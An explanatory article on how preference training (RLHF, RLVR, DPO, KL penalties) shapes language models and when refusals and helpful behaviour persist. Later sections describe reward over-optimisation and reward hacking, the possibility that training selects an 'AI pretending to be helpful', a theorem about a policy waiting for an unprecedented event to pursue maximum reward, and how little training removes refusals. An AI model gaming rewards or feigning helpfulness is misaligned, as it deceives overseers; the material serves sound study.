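# Why helpful and harmless behaviour trained by reinforcement learning persists in language models, and when it does not

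## Next-token training, then preference training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every fragment that could come next. Developers turn such a network into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude in two phases. During pre-training, usually the longer phase, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text, including web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the network useful and safe to talk to, including training it to follow instructions, answer in ways people find useful, and decline requests that could do harm. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces responses, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that highly rated responses become more likely.

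The assistant's good behaviour is therefore added late, to a network that first learned something else. Developers often keep training a model after adding this behaviour, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. The behaviour sometimes survives, but in other cases a little training removes it. To explain the difference, we first need to look at what each phase does to the network.

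### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The larger models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. At every position in a text such a model outputs 250,624 probabilities, which add up to one. Training compares them with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, averaged over the text:

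$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine the network's output. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is 1.39. With a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and with a probability of 1 it would be zero. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The K2 Team pre-trained its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens.

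Next-token training does not take into account whether the text is true or kind. The model learns to predict a forum thread in which someone explains how to pick a lock in the same way as one in which someone refuses.

Next-token training produces a base model, which treats a question as the beginning of a document. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Lambert also gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on a Llama 3.1 model, gave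 the name and the dates in office and stopped. The base model could already produce the fact, and post-training changed how the model responded. Anthropic explains in *The persona selection model* that even without post-training, a base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant if it is given a document laid out as a conversation and writes the assistant's part.

### The stages of a current recipe

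NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the training of a recent open model stage by stage. For Super, the larger version, NVIDIA first trained an existing base model on another trillion tokens to match a bigger model's next-token probabilities. It then did shorter runs on Indian languages and very long documents, followed by midtraining, which is further next-token training on chosen documents. Midtraining used 65.4 billion tokens, mostly from software repositories and bug reports with their fixes, with 10% from recordings of AI agents at work.

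Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained the model to reproduce example responses. It used the same next-token loss as before, except that developers normally compute the loss only on the assistant's words. NVIDIA's examples covered chat, reasoning, tool use and safety, and the safety examples included new material on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards.

Two kinds of RL followed, run at the same time. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response. One of NVIDIA's collections holds 2,847 training problems from programming contests. The system compiles the model's solution, runs it against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. No program can check in this way whether a reply was tactful or a refusal was warranted, so for such cases developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback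 (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the response.

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have retrained to output a single number for a prompt and a response. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, or an AI judge does so from written criteria, and training widens the gap between the preferred response's score and the other's. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

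$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that a lead of one point means 73% and a lead of three points 95%. In RLHF proper, the model writes several responses to a prompt (16 in NVIDIA's case), the reward model scores each, and the algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well and lowers that of the rest. In this role the language model goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses.

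NVIDIA added a step in which it trained several specialist copies of the model, then trained the main model to match each specialist on that specialist's kind of prompt. One specialist, an "alignment teacher", learned chat quality mainly through RLHF.

Other developers arrange the stages differently. NVIDIA ran RLVR first and then RLHF as a separate stage for the previous model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The K2 Team trained its flagship using RL with automatic verifiers and did SFT last. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put direct preference optimisation (DPO) between SFT and RLVR. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

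Anthropic describes post-training as promoting responses in which the assistant is knowledgeable and helpful, and suppressing those in which it is ineffective or harmful. These recipes define "helpful" and "harmless" only through examples and scores. A response is helpful to the extent that raters, or the model standing in for them, prefer it as an answer to the request. It is harmless to the extent that they do not mark it down for doing or assisting damage, which for a dangerous request often means that they favour a refusal. The raters' habits therefore affect what the model learns. Lambert notes that many people like longer answers when they judge quickly, so RLHF tends to make models wordy. The behaviour that can persist is whatever the examples and scores taught, which may only roughly match what the developers intended.

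RLHF and RLVR are both on-policy, meaning that the model trains on responses it has just produced, whereas in SFT the responses usually come from people or other models. This difference matters a good deal for which behaviours persist later. In practice, the training isn't always strictly on-policy. NVIDIA's final stage, for instance, accepts responses from a version of the model one update old and corrects for the mismatch.

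### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual yardstick for the change between two versions of a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a base model, given some borderline request, complies half the time and refuses half the time, and that after post-training it refuses 90% of the time. The divergence of the trained model from the base model is

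$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

The KL divergence would be zero if nothing had changed. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. The starting point matters far more. If the base model had refused only once in a thousand times, the KL divergence for the same 90% refusal rate would be 5.9. By this measure, making a rare response the usual one is a much larger change than strengthening a response the model already gives often.

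A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. Many also subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during RL to keep the model close to its starting point. This penalty is optional, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes RLVR runs without it.

### Two meanings of "next-token predictor"

People often say that an assistant is still just a next-token predictor. As a description of its output, this is right. At each step of a reply the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one, and the model continues from there. RL leaves that procedure alone. As a description of the loss that shaped the model, the phrase stops being accurate once RL begins. The settings in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study that retrained a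 small model of the OLMo 2 family, make the switch visible:

| Stage | Text in the update | Objective | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | chosen documents | next-token loss | 0.1 |
| SFT | example conversations | next-token loss on the assistant's tokens | 0 |
| DPO | preferred and rejected responses | widen the gap between the two | 0 |
| RLVR | the model's own responses | raise the verifier's score, with a small KL penalty | 0.01 |

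By the last row there is no document whose next token the model has to match.

SFT and RL nonetheless have similar update rules. SFT moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that makes a supplied response $y$ to the prompt $x$ more probable. The basic form of RL moves them along $A\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is a response the model wrote and $A$, the advantage, is how much better or worse than expected it scored. When $A$ is positive, the model in effect imitates its own response, and when $A$ is negative, the update makes that response less probable. SFT makes a response less probable only indirectly, by making others more probable. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* uses the same form of update even in its last stage. For each token that the main model writes, $A$ is the logarithm of the specialist's probability minus the logarithm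 of the model's own, so a token that the specialist rates at 0.6 and the model at 0.3 has an $A$ of 0.69. RL therefore adjusts the same probabilities that pre-training set up, but it does so to favour responses that score well rather than to match supplied text.

### What stops when pre-training stops

A loss changes weights only while an algorithm computes its gradient and applies it. Nobody computes the loss on the pre-training corpus after pre-training ends, so it no longer affects the weights. The weights are numbers stored in a file, so they do not drift back towards earlier values between training runs, and ordinary use does not change them. Weight decay, the setting in the table's last column, operates only during training, and it shrinks weights slightly towards zero rather than towards their pre-trained values.

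Pre-training takes much longer than post-training, but the two happen in sequence. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days, including midtraining and training on long documents. Post-training took about 9 days, including several runs of each stage to find good settings. If both phases updated the weights at the same time, one would expect the larger to dominate. Pre-training instead determines the network that post-training starts from, which matters a great deal, but it no longer updates the weights once post-training begins.

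Developers can include the pre-training loss in later stages of training. A fifth of the tokens in NVIDIA's midtraining came from the earlier pre-training mixture, and some RLHF recipes add pre-training gradients to the RL update. But NVIDIA's mixture did not do enough to protect the model's performance on very long texts. Midtraining used texts of up to 256,000 tokens and cut the model's score on a test with million-token texts from 79.9 to 33.5, even though 5% of the mixture was long-document data. NVIDIA had to train on another 9 billion tokens of the long-document recipe to bring the score to 81.0.

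In that case, earlier learning did not return, which fits the view that nothing constantly pushes against trained behaviour. But nothing was pushing against the long-document skill either, and it still got worse when the model was trained on something else. Later training on mathematics or code changes the same weights that produce refusals and polite answers, so the absence of an opposing force cannot by itself explain why those behaviours survive.

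### Three senses of persistence

"The behaviour persists" can mean that it carries over to new kinds of prompt, such as another language, a longer conversation or a task with tools, while the weights stay fixed. Researchers test this by training on one kind of prompt and measuring on another. Lambert reports an experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained a model to follow written compass directions through city streets, then tested it with "left" and "right". RL raised its accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. The skill is navigation, so the result is only indirect evidence that a refusal learned in one setting will carry over to another.

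The claim can also be about later training on unrelated tasks. This training changes the weights, but nothing in the new data or reward favours dropping the old behaviour. The test is to measure that behaviour before and after the training. Lambert's example is Tülu 3, whose RL stage used only mathematics prompts and left its abilities intact across a broad set of tests. The long-document case shows that this does not always happen.

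Later training may also directly oppose the behaviour, for example by showing the model examples of compliance with harmful requests or rewarding it for complying. The relevant measurement is then how much of this training it takes to remove the refusals. That amount is hard to predict from how well refusals survive training on unrelated tasks. A model that still refuses after thousands of updates on mathematics may stop after a short run that rewards compliance, because training on mathematics weakens refusals only as a side effect, if at all, while rewarding compliance weakens them directly.

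## How preference training changes the model's probabilities

RLHF changes how likely the model is to write each reply, so rewarding compliance directly makes refusals less likely. These changes build up over many small updates, and the arithmetic of a single update explains much about which behaviours training can affect.

### A single update

Suppose someone has locked their keys in their car and asks a chatbot what to do. For simplicity, assume the model has only three possible replies. With probability 0.6 it refuses to help with breaking into cars, with probability 0.3 it tells the user to call a locksmith, and with probability 0.1 it gives a fuller answer that covers spare keys, roadside assistance and proof of ownership. The reward model scores these replies 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

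The training algorithm first samples some replies from the current model. Say it draws four: two refusals, one locksmith reply and one fuller answer. Their average reward is 0.75, and subtracting this from each reward gives advantages of −0.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25. The algorithm then moves the weights along

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t})$$

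where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $x$ the prompt, $y_{i,t}$ the token at position $t$ of reply $i$, and $A_i$ that reply's advantage. This is the basic RL update from the previous section, usually called the policy gradient, written out token by token. The inner sum is there because the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. One score for the whole reply becomes a push on every token in it.

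The update affects some tokens more than others. Before the network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. For a sampled token with probability $p$, the gradient on that token's raw score is $A(1-p)$. The gradient is therefore $0.01A$ for a token with probability 0.99 and $0.8A$ for one with probability 0.2. Most words in a fluent sentence are nearly certain given the words before them, so their scores hardly change. The update mainly affects words where the reply could have continued differently, such as the opening words that separate "I can't help" from "Call a locksmith".

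How often the model writes a reply matters as much as how well the reply scores. If we treat the three replies as single choices, the average push on each is its probability times its reward minus the expected reward, with the subtraction done first. The expected reward is 0.5 at the start, so the push is −0.30 for the refusal and 0.15 for each of the other two. Those two are equal because the fuller answer's reward is three times as far above the average as the locksmith reply's, but the model writes it a third as often. A reply that the model writes once in a thousand times has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples, and no reward can reinforce it until it appears.

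### PPO and GRPO

Sampling replies takes time, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch, commonly between one and four according to Lambert. After the first step the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the replies. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that early RLHF relied on, corrects for this with the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. PPO maximises

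$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated range. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token that had a probability of 0.30 in a reply with a positive advantage. Once its probability passes 0.36 the gradient is zero, and the batch pushes it no further. With a negative advantage, the push stops below 0.24.

Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change in one batch, but changes can accumulate over many batches. Each new batch is sampled from the updated model, and the clipping range is reset around that model's probabilities. At a factor of 1.2 per batch, a token's probability could rise from 0.001 to 0.9 in 38 batches.

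PPO also trains a second network, the value function, to predict from each point in a reply how much reward is still to come. The advantage then differs from token to token. If the predicted reward drops when the model writes "I can't", PPO lowers the probability of those words rather than that of the polite sentence that follows. This requires training another large network and holding it in memory.

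Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, does not use the value function. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt, as in the car example, and uses the group's average score as the baseline. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. A clumsy phrase in a high-scoring reply therefore becomes more likely along with the rest of the reply, until other sampled replies score just as well without it.

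The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight answers to a mathematics problem is right, that answer's advantage is 2.65. If four are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. Some developers now leave this step out, including Ettinger and colleagues for Olmo 3, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. But Lambert points out that a hard question with only one correct answer in the group may be the most useful one in the batch, and leaving out the step gives it less weight. In either version, a group whose replies all earn the same reward has advantages of zero and contributes nothing. If a model already refuses a prompt every time, it gets no further training in refusal from that prompt.

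### The penalty for moving away

If developers maximise the reward model's score and nothing else, the policy can move towards replies that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The KL penalty guards against this. With $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the full objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the expected reward, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second. With $\beta = 1$, each nat of divergence (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) cancels one point of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations usually apply the reward model's score at the end of the reply and spread the penalty over its tokens. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gave it 0.25, the penalty for that token is $0.69\beta$. PPO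 traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term.

The penalty is the only part of this procedure that keeps pulling the model towards an earlier one. That earlier model, $\pi_0$, is normally the model after SFT, so the penalty pulls towards answering like an assistant, not towards producing raw web text. The penalty stops applying when the run ends. If developers later start another run with a penalty, they usually measure distance from the model they have by then, so the new penalty favours keeping whatever the first run taught.

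### The optimum

The KL divergence is itself an average over replies drawn from $\pi$, so both terms of the objective fit into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, fixes that:

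$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Putting $\pi^*$ back into the sum gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Comparing two replies makes the result easier to read, because $Z$ cancels:

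$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

At the optimum, the odds between any two replies are their starting odds multiplied by a factor that, for a given $\beta$, depends only on the difference in reward. A one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds by 2.72 when $\beta = 1$ and by 7.39 when $\beta = 0.5$.

For the locked car with $\beta = 1$, the three products $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$ are 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, and their total $Z$ is 2.154. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives the fourth column below.

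| Reply | Reward | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Locksmith | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Fuller answer | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Expected reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| KL from start (nats) | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.30 |

Giving the fuller answer every time would earn the highest reward, 2, but at $\beta = 1$ the penalty would be 2.30, making the total −0.30. The optimum earns less reward but has a higher total, 0.77.

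A reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero for any $\beta$ above zero, because the formula multiplies by $\pi_0$. Language models don't assign probabilities of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. For a reply that starts at one in a billion to become as likely as one that starts near certainty, its reward must be about $21\beta$ higher.

Without a KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring reply, even if it scores only slightly better than the others. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this undesirable result distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward measured human preference perfectly, because the optimal model would still write only the highest-scoring text.

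The formula also gives a first idea of what later training does, if the trained model takes the place of $\pi_0$. If later training gives all three replies the same reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ cancels against $Z$ and the probabilities stay at 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. If it instead reverses the first reward, giving the replies 0, −1 and −2, again with $\beta = 1$, the new optimum is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the model began. In this idealised picture, behaviour survives a reward that doesn't bear on it, and an equal and opposite reward undoes it completely. The picture is incomplete because it treats each prompt separately. Neither the reward nor the penalty covers prompts that are missing from the run, but a real network answers those with the same weights that the run is changing, so its answers to them can change too.

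### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs given evidence. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then divides by the total over all hypotheses. Here the replies are the hypotheses, the starting model gives their prior probabilities, and $e^{r/\beta}$, which is larger for replies with higher reward, takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

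In the car example, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, because only the differences between rewards matter. With $\beta = 1$, the factors $e^{r}$ are then 0.14 for the refusal, 0.37 for the locksmith reply and 1 for the fuller answer. We can read them as the chances that a judge would accept each reply. The trained model then gives each reply the probability it would have if we sampled from the starting model and kept only the replies the judge accepted. Halving $\beta$ squares the factors, as if two independent judges both had to accept the reply. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The target of training is then the starting model's distribution of texts, conditional on their being inoffensive.

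On this view, pre-training and SFT supply the prior, and the reward supplies evidence that reweights it, so next-token training and preference training aren't competing objectives. The resulting model keeps the starting model's grammar, knowledge and relative probabilities wherever the reward is the same across outputs. Korbak later developed this idea in a doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which treats RLHF as a special case of matching a model to a target distribution.

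Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF succeeds because it brings the model close to a target distribution, rather than because it pursues reward. Their evidence is that RL without a KL term tends to degrade a model's text, while a non-RL method that minimises a related divergence gives results comparable to RLHF's. They acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, expected reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

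### DPO from the same formula

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from solving the optimum for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Any policy can thus stand in for a reward model, since its reward for a reply is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become. $Z$ is a sum over all possible replies, which nobody can compute, but the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z$ is the same for both and drops out. The DPO loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the raters' actual choice:

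$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen reply, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. We can check this against the table. At $\beta = 1$, the refusal's probability fell from 0.60 to 0.28, a log ratio of −0.77, and the locksmith reply's rose from 0.30 to 0.38, a log ratio of 0.23. The log ratios differ by 1, which equals the gap between the two replies' rewards.

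DPO and RLHF have the same optimum but approach it differently. DPO normally trains on a fixed set of reply pairs written by other models or earlier versions of the same model, and its loss depends only on the gap between the two replies in each pair. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both replies, the rejected one more than the chosen one. The lost probability moves to other replies, possibly ones that the data never covered.

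### How far real training follows the formula

No real training run reaches $\pi^*$. Training uses a limited number of samples and stops after a set number of steps, and the network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. Developers also stop early on purpose, because further training can make a model worse.

Researchers have studied this problem, reward over-optimisation, since the first years of RLHF. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton built a stand-in for true human preferences and trained policies on an imperfect proxy for it. As the policies moved further from their starting point, the true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment from the same year that split human preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first reward model. After about 150,000 training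 samples, the policy's score on the first reward model kept improving, but its score on the second did not. The policies had found replies that scored well on one particular reward model, for example by sounding confident at great length.

The KL penalty was the standard defence, but it may add less than the formula suggests. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out that Gao also found that an explicit penalty gave more proxy reward but no more true reward at the same KL distance. They think that stopping a run at some KL threshold is itself a form of KL regularisation, and that it may not matter much which form developers use. However, they don't think Korbak and colleagues' mathematical result strictly holds for runs that only stop early. The higher proxy reward also shows that the penalty led to a different policy.

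Hubinger and colleagues leave open what they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, that a model after RLHF still predicts text, but under a condition, roughly "given that this reply is good". If the hypothesis is false, training may have turned the predictor into something that pursues reward, perhaps by reusing mechanisms that predicted goal-directed people. The Bayesian formula is consistent with the hypothesis but can't establish it, because it describes only the probabilities of replies to the training prompts, not how the network computes them. Even if the hypothesis is true, a reward for helpfulness could select the condition "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both conditions favour the same replies in training but could lead to very different ones elsewhere.

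Recent practice has moved further from the formula. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty, but that many recipes for training reasoning with verifiable rewards have dropped it. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it for Olmo 3 to allow freer updates, and report that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes setting the penalty by domain, with a weak one or none for mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because the two GPUs used didn't have enough memory for a reference model alongside the policy.

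These runs are evidence against the strongest form of the collapse argument. RL without a penalty can produce good models, though their replies often become less varied. One reason the models don't collapse completely is that the runs stop well short of the optimum. Another is that a right-or-wrong reward has no single best reply. If the locksmith reply and the fuller answer both counted as correct, training with a very small penalty would lead to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the same ratio as in the starting model. With no penalty, every split between the two earns the same reward, so the result depends on chance and the details of the algorithm. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without the penalty the objective no longer refers to the base model, so the model can forget. Whether it does depends on how far the updates move it from the base model, and on-policy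 updates tend not to move it far.

Developers can keep the penalty and still let the model change a lot over several rounds of training. After some number of steps, they reset the reference by replacing $\pi_0$ with the current policy, so the penalty limits only how far the model moves within each round. In the car example, two full rounds at $\beta = 1$ would change the probabilities from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to those in the $\beta = 1$ column, and then to those in the $\beta = 0.5$ column. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared such resets with lowering $\beta$, either from the beginning or step by step. In theory, the step-by-step schedule leads to the same optimum as the resets, but the resets gave better results. The paper's explanation is that each new reference keeps the policy near replies that the reward model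 can still judge well.

### Closeness is not safety

The KL penalty also has a safety rationale. If the starting model imitates people who would never do something terrible, a policy that stays close to it shouldn't either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this reasoning fails when the starting model only predicts what those people would do.

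Suppose a model is trained to imitate people who never take a certain action, but it can't rule the action out and gives it a probability of 1%. A policy with the same probabilities as this imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the people. Pre-training rewards a model for giving enough probability to what people write, but it gives much weaker assurance that people would write everything to which the model gives some probability.

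The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours shorter ones. In a situation unlike any in its data, the predictor still gives some probability to the people it imitates suddenly switching to a new behaviour, and it gives simpler behaviours more probability. "Choose whatever gets the most reward" is simple to specify. A policy can therefore wait for an unprecedented event and then pursue nearly the maximum reward, while its total KL divergence from the predictor stays small. The bound on this divergence depends on the length of the shortest descriptions of the reward and the event, and hardly at all on how much data the predictor has seen.

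To test parts of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an RL agent on top of Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the untouched base model wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, which ran up to 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to make the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5, which was a reliable reward. Nearly all the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because the base model itself predicts more silence once a transcript contains several silences. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the base model's teacher was preferred to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the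 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent probably diverged more from human behaviour than from the model of it. When they made the conversation longer but kept the total budget the same, the divergence per token fell, but the silences were at least as frequent. They conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

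The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from being the best way to earn this reward, so the step from high reward to simplicity remains untested. The theorem also assumes an ideal predictor that is far from any real network. Cohen and colleagues still consider KL divergence a better constraint than the main alternative they examined, because it at least prevents training from making impossible actions possible. They propose measuring it from a more cautious imitator, which gives an action no more probability than any of its plausible hypotheses does and asks a human for help when the resulting probabilities add up to too little. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

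The same arithmetic applies to refusals. Raising compliance with a dangerous request from once in a thousand times to nine times in ten uses the same 5.9 nats as the opposite change in the previous section, well within the smaller of the two budgets. A later training run can therefore remove most of a safe model's refusals on such a request while staying close to that model by the usual measure.

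## Where the two objectives conflict

KL divergence measures how far post-training has moved a model, but not whether the model has become worse at anything. To find out, researchers test the model before and after post-training on abilities that pre-training rewarded. They have mainly measured its loss on ordinary text, its scores on benchmarks of knowledge and skill, its calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) and the diversity of its output.

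Post-training usually makes at least one of these worse. Sometimes this is because pre-training and preference training favour different outputs for the same prompt. In other cases, preference training on one kind of prompt damages the model's predictions on another, because the same weights produce both. The second problem is easier to repair than the first.

### Early measurements

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a base model whose largest version has 175 billion weights. They trained it by SFT and then PPO, using demonstrations and rankings from contractors. The resulting model followed instructions far better, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. On SQuADv2, a reading test in which some questions have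 no answer in the passage, the largest model's score fell from 69.75 to 51.95. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the weights after pre-training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the weights after safety training. A negative tax means that the model improved.

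In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the alignment tax varied with model size. They trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion weights and averaged their accuracy over seven tests of language, common sense, science and trivia. The small models got worse after RLHF. The 13-billion and 52-billion models improved on prompts without worked examples and stayed level on prompts with them. Bai and colleagues suggest that large models forget less during fine-tuning, and warn that research on small models alone could mislead. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because InstructGPT had an alignment tax at 175 billion weights.

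OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, which was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. But post-training did affect calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. The base model came close to this on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and post-training made its calibration there significantly worse.

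Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) carried out the first careful study of diversity, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by PPO with a KL penalty. For each of 500 inputs, they sampled 16 outputs and measured how much these differed in wording, meaning and logical content. The RLHF model did better than the SFT model on unfamiliar material, such as news articles, but its outputs for the same input were much less varied.

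### InstructGPT's pre-training term

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by putting the pre-training objective back into RL. In the notation of the previous section, they maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the usual RLHF objective, where $x$ is a prompt that an OpenAI customer submitted. In the second part, $z$ is a piece of GPT-3's pre-training text, so raising $\log\pi(z)$ lowers the pre-training loss. The coefficients were $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$. For each small batch, the algorithm added the gradients of the two parts before changing the weights. It used eight pieces of pre-training text for every reply the model wrote, which doubled the training time.

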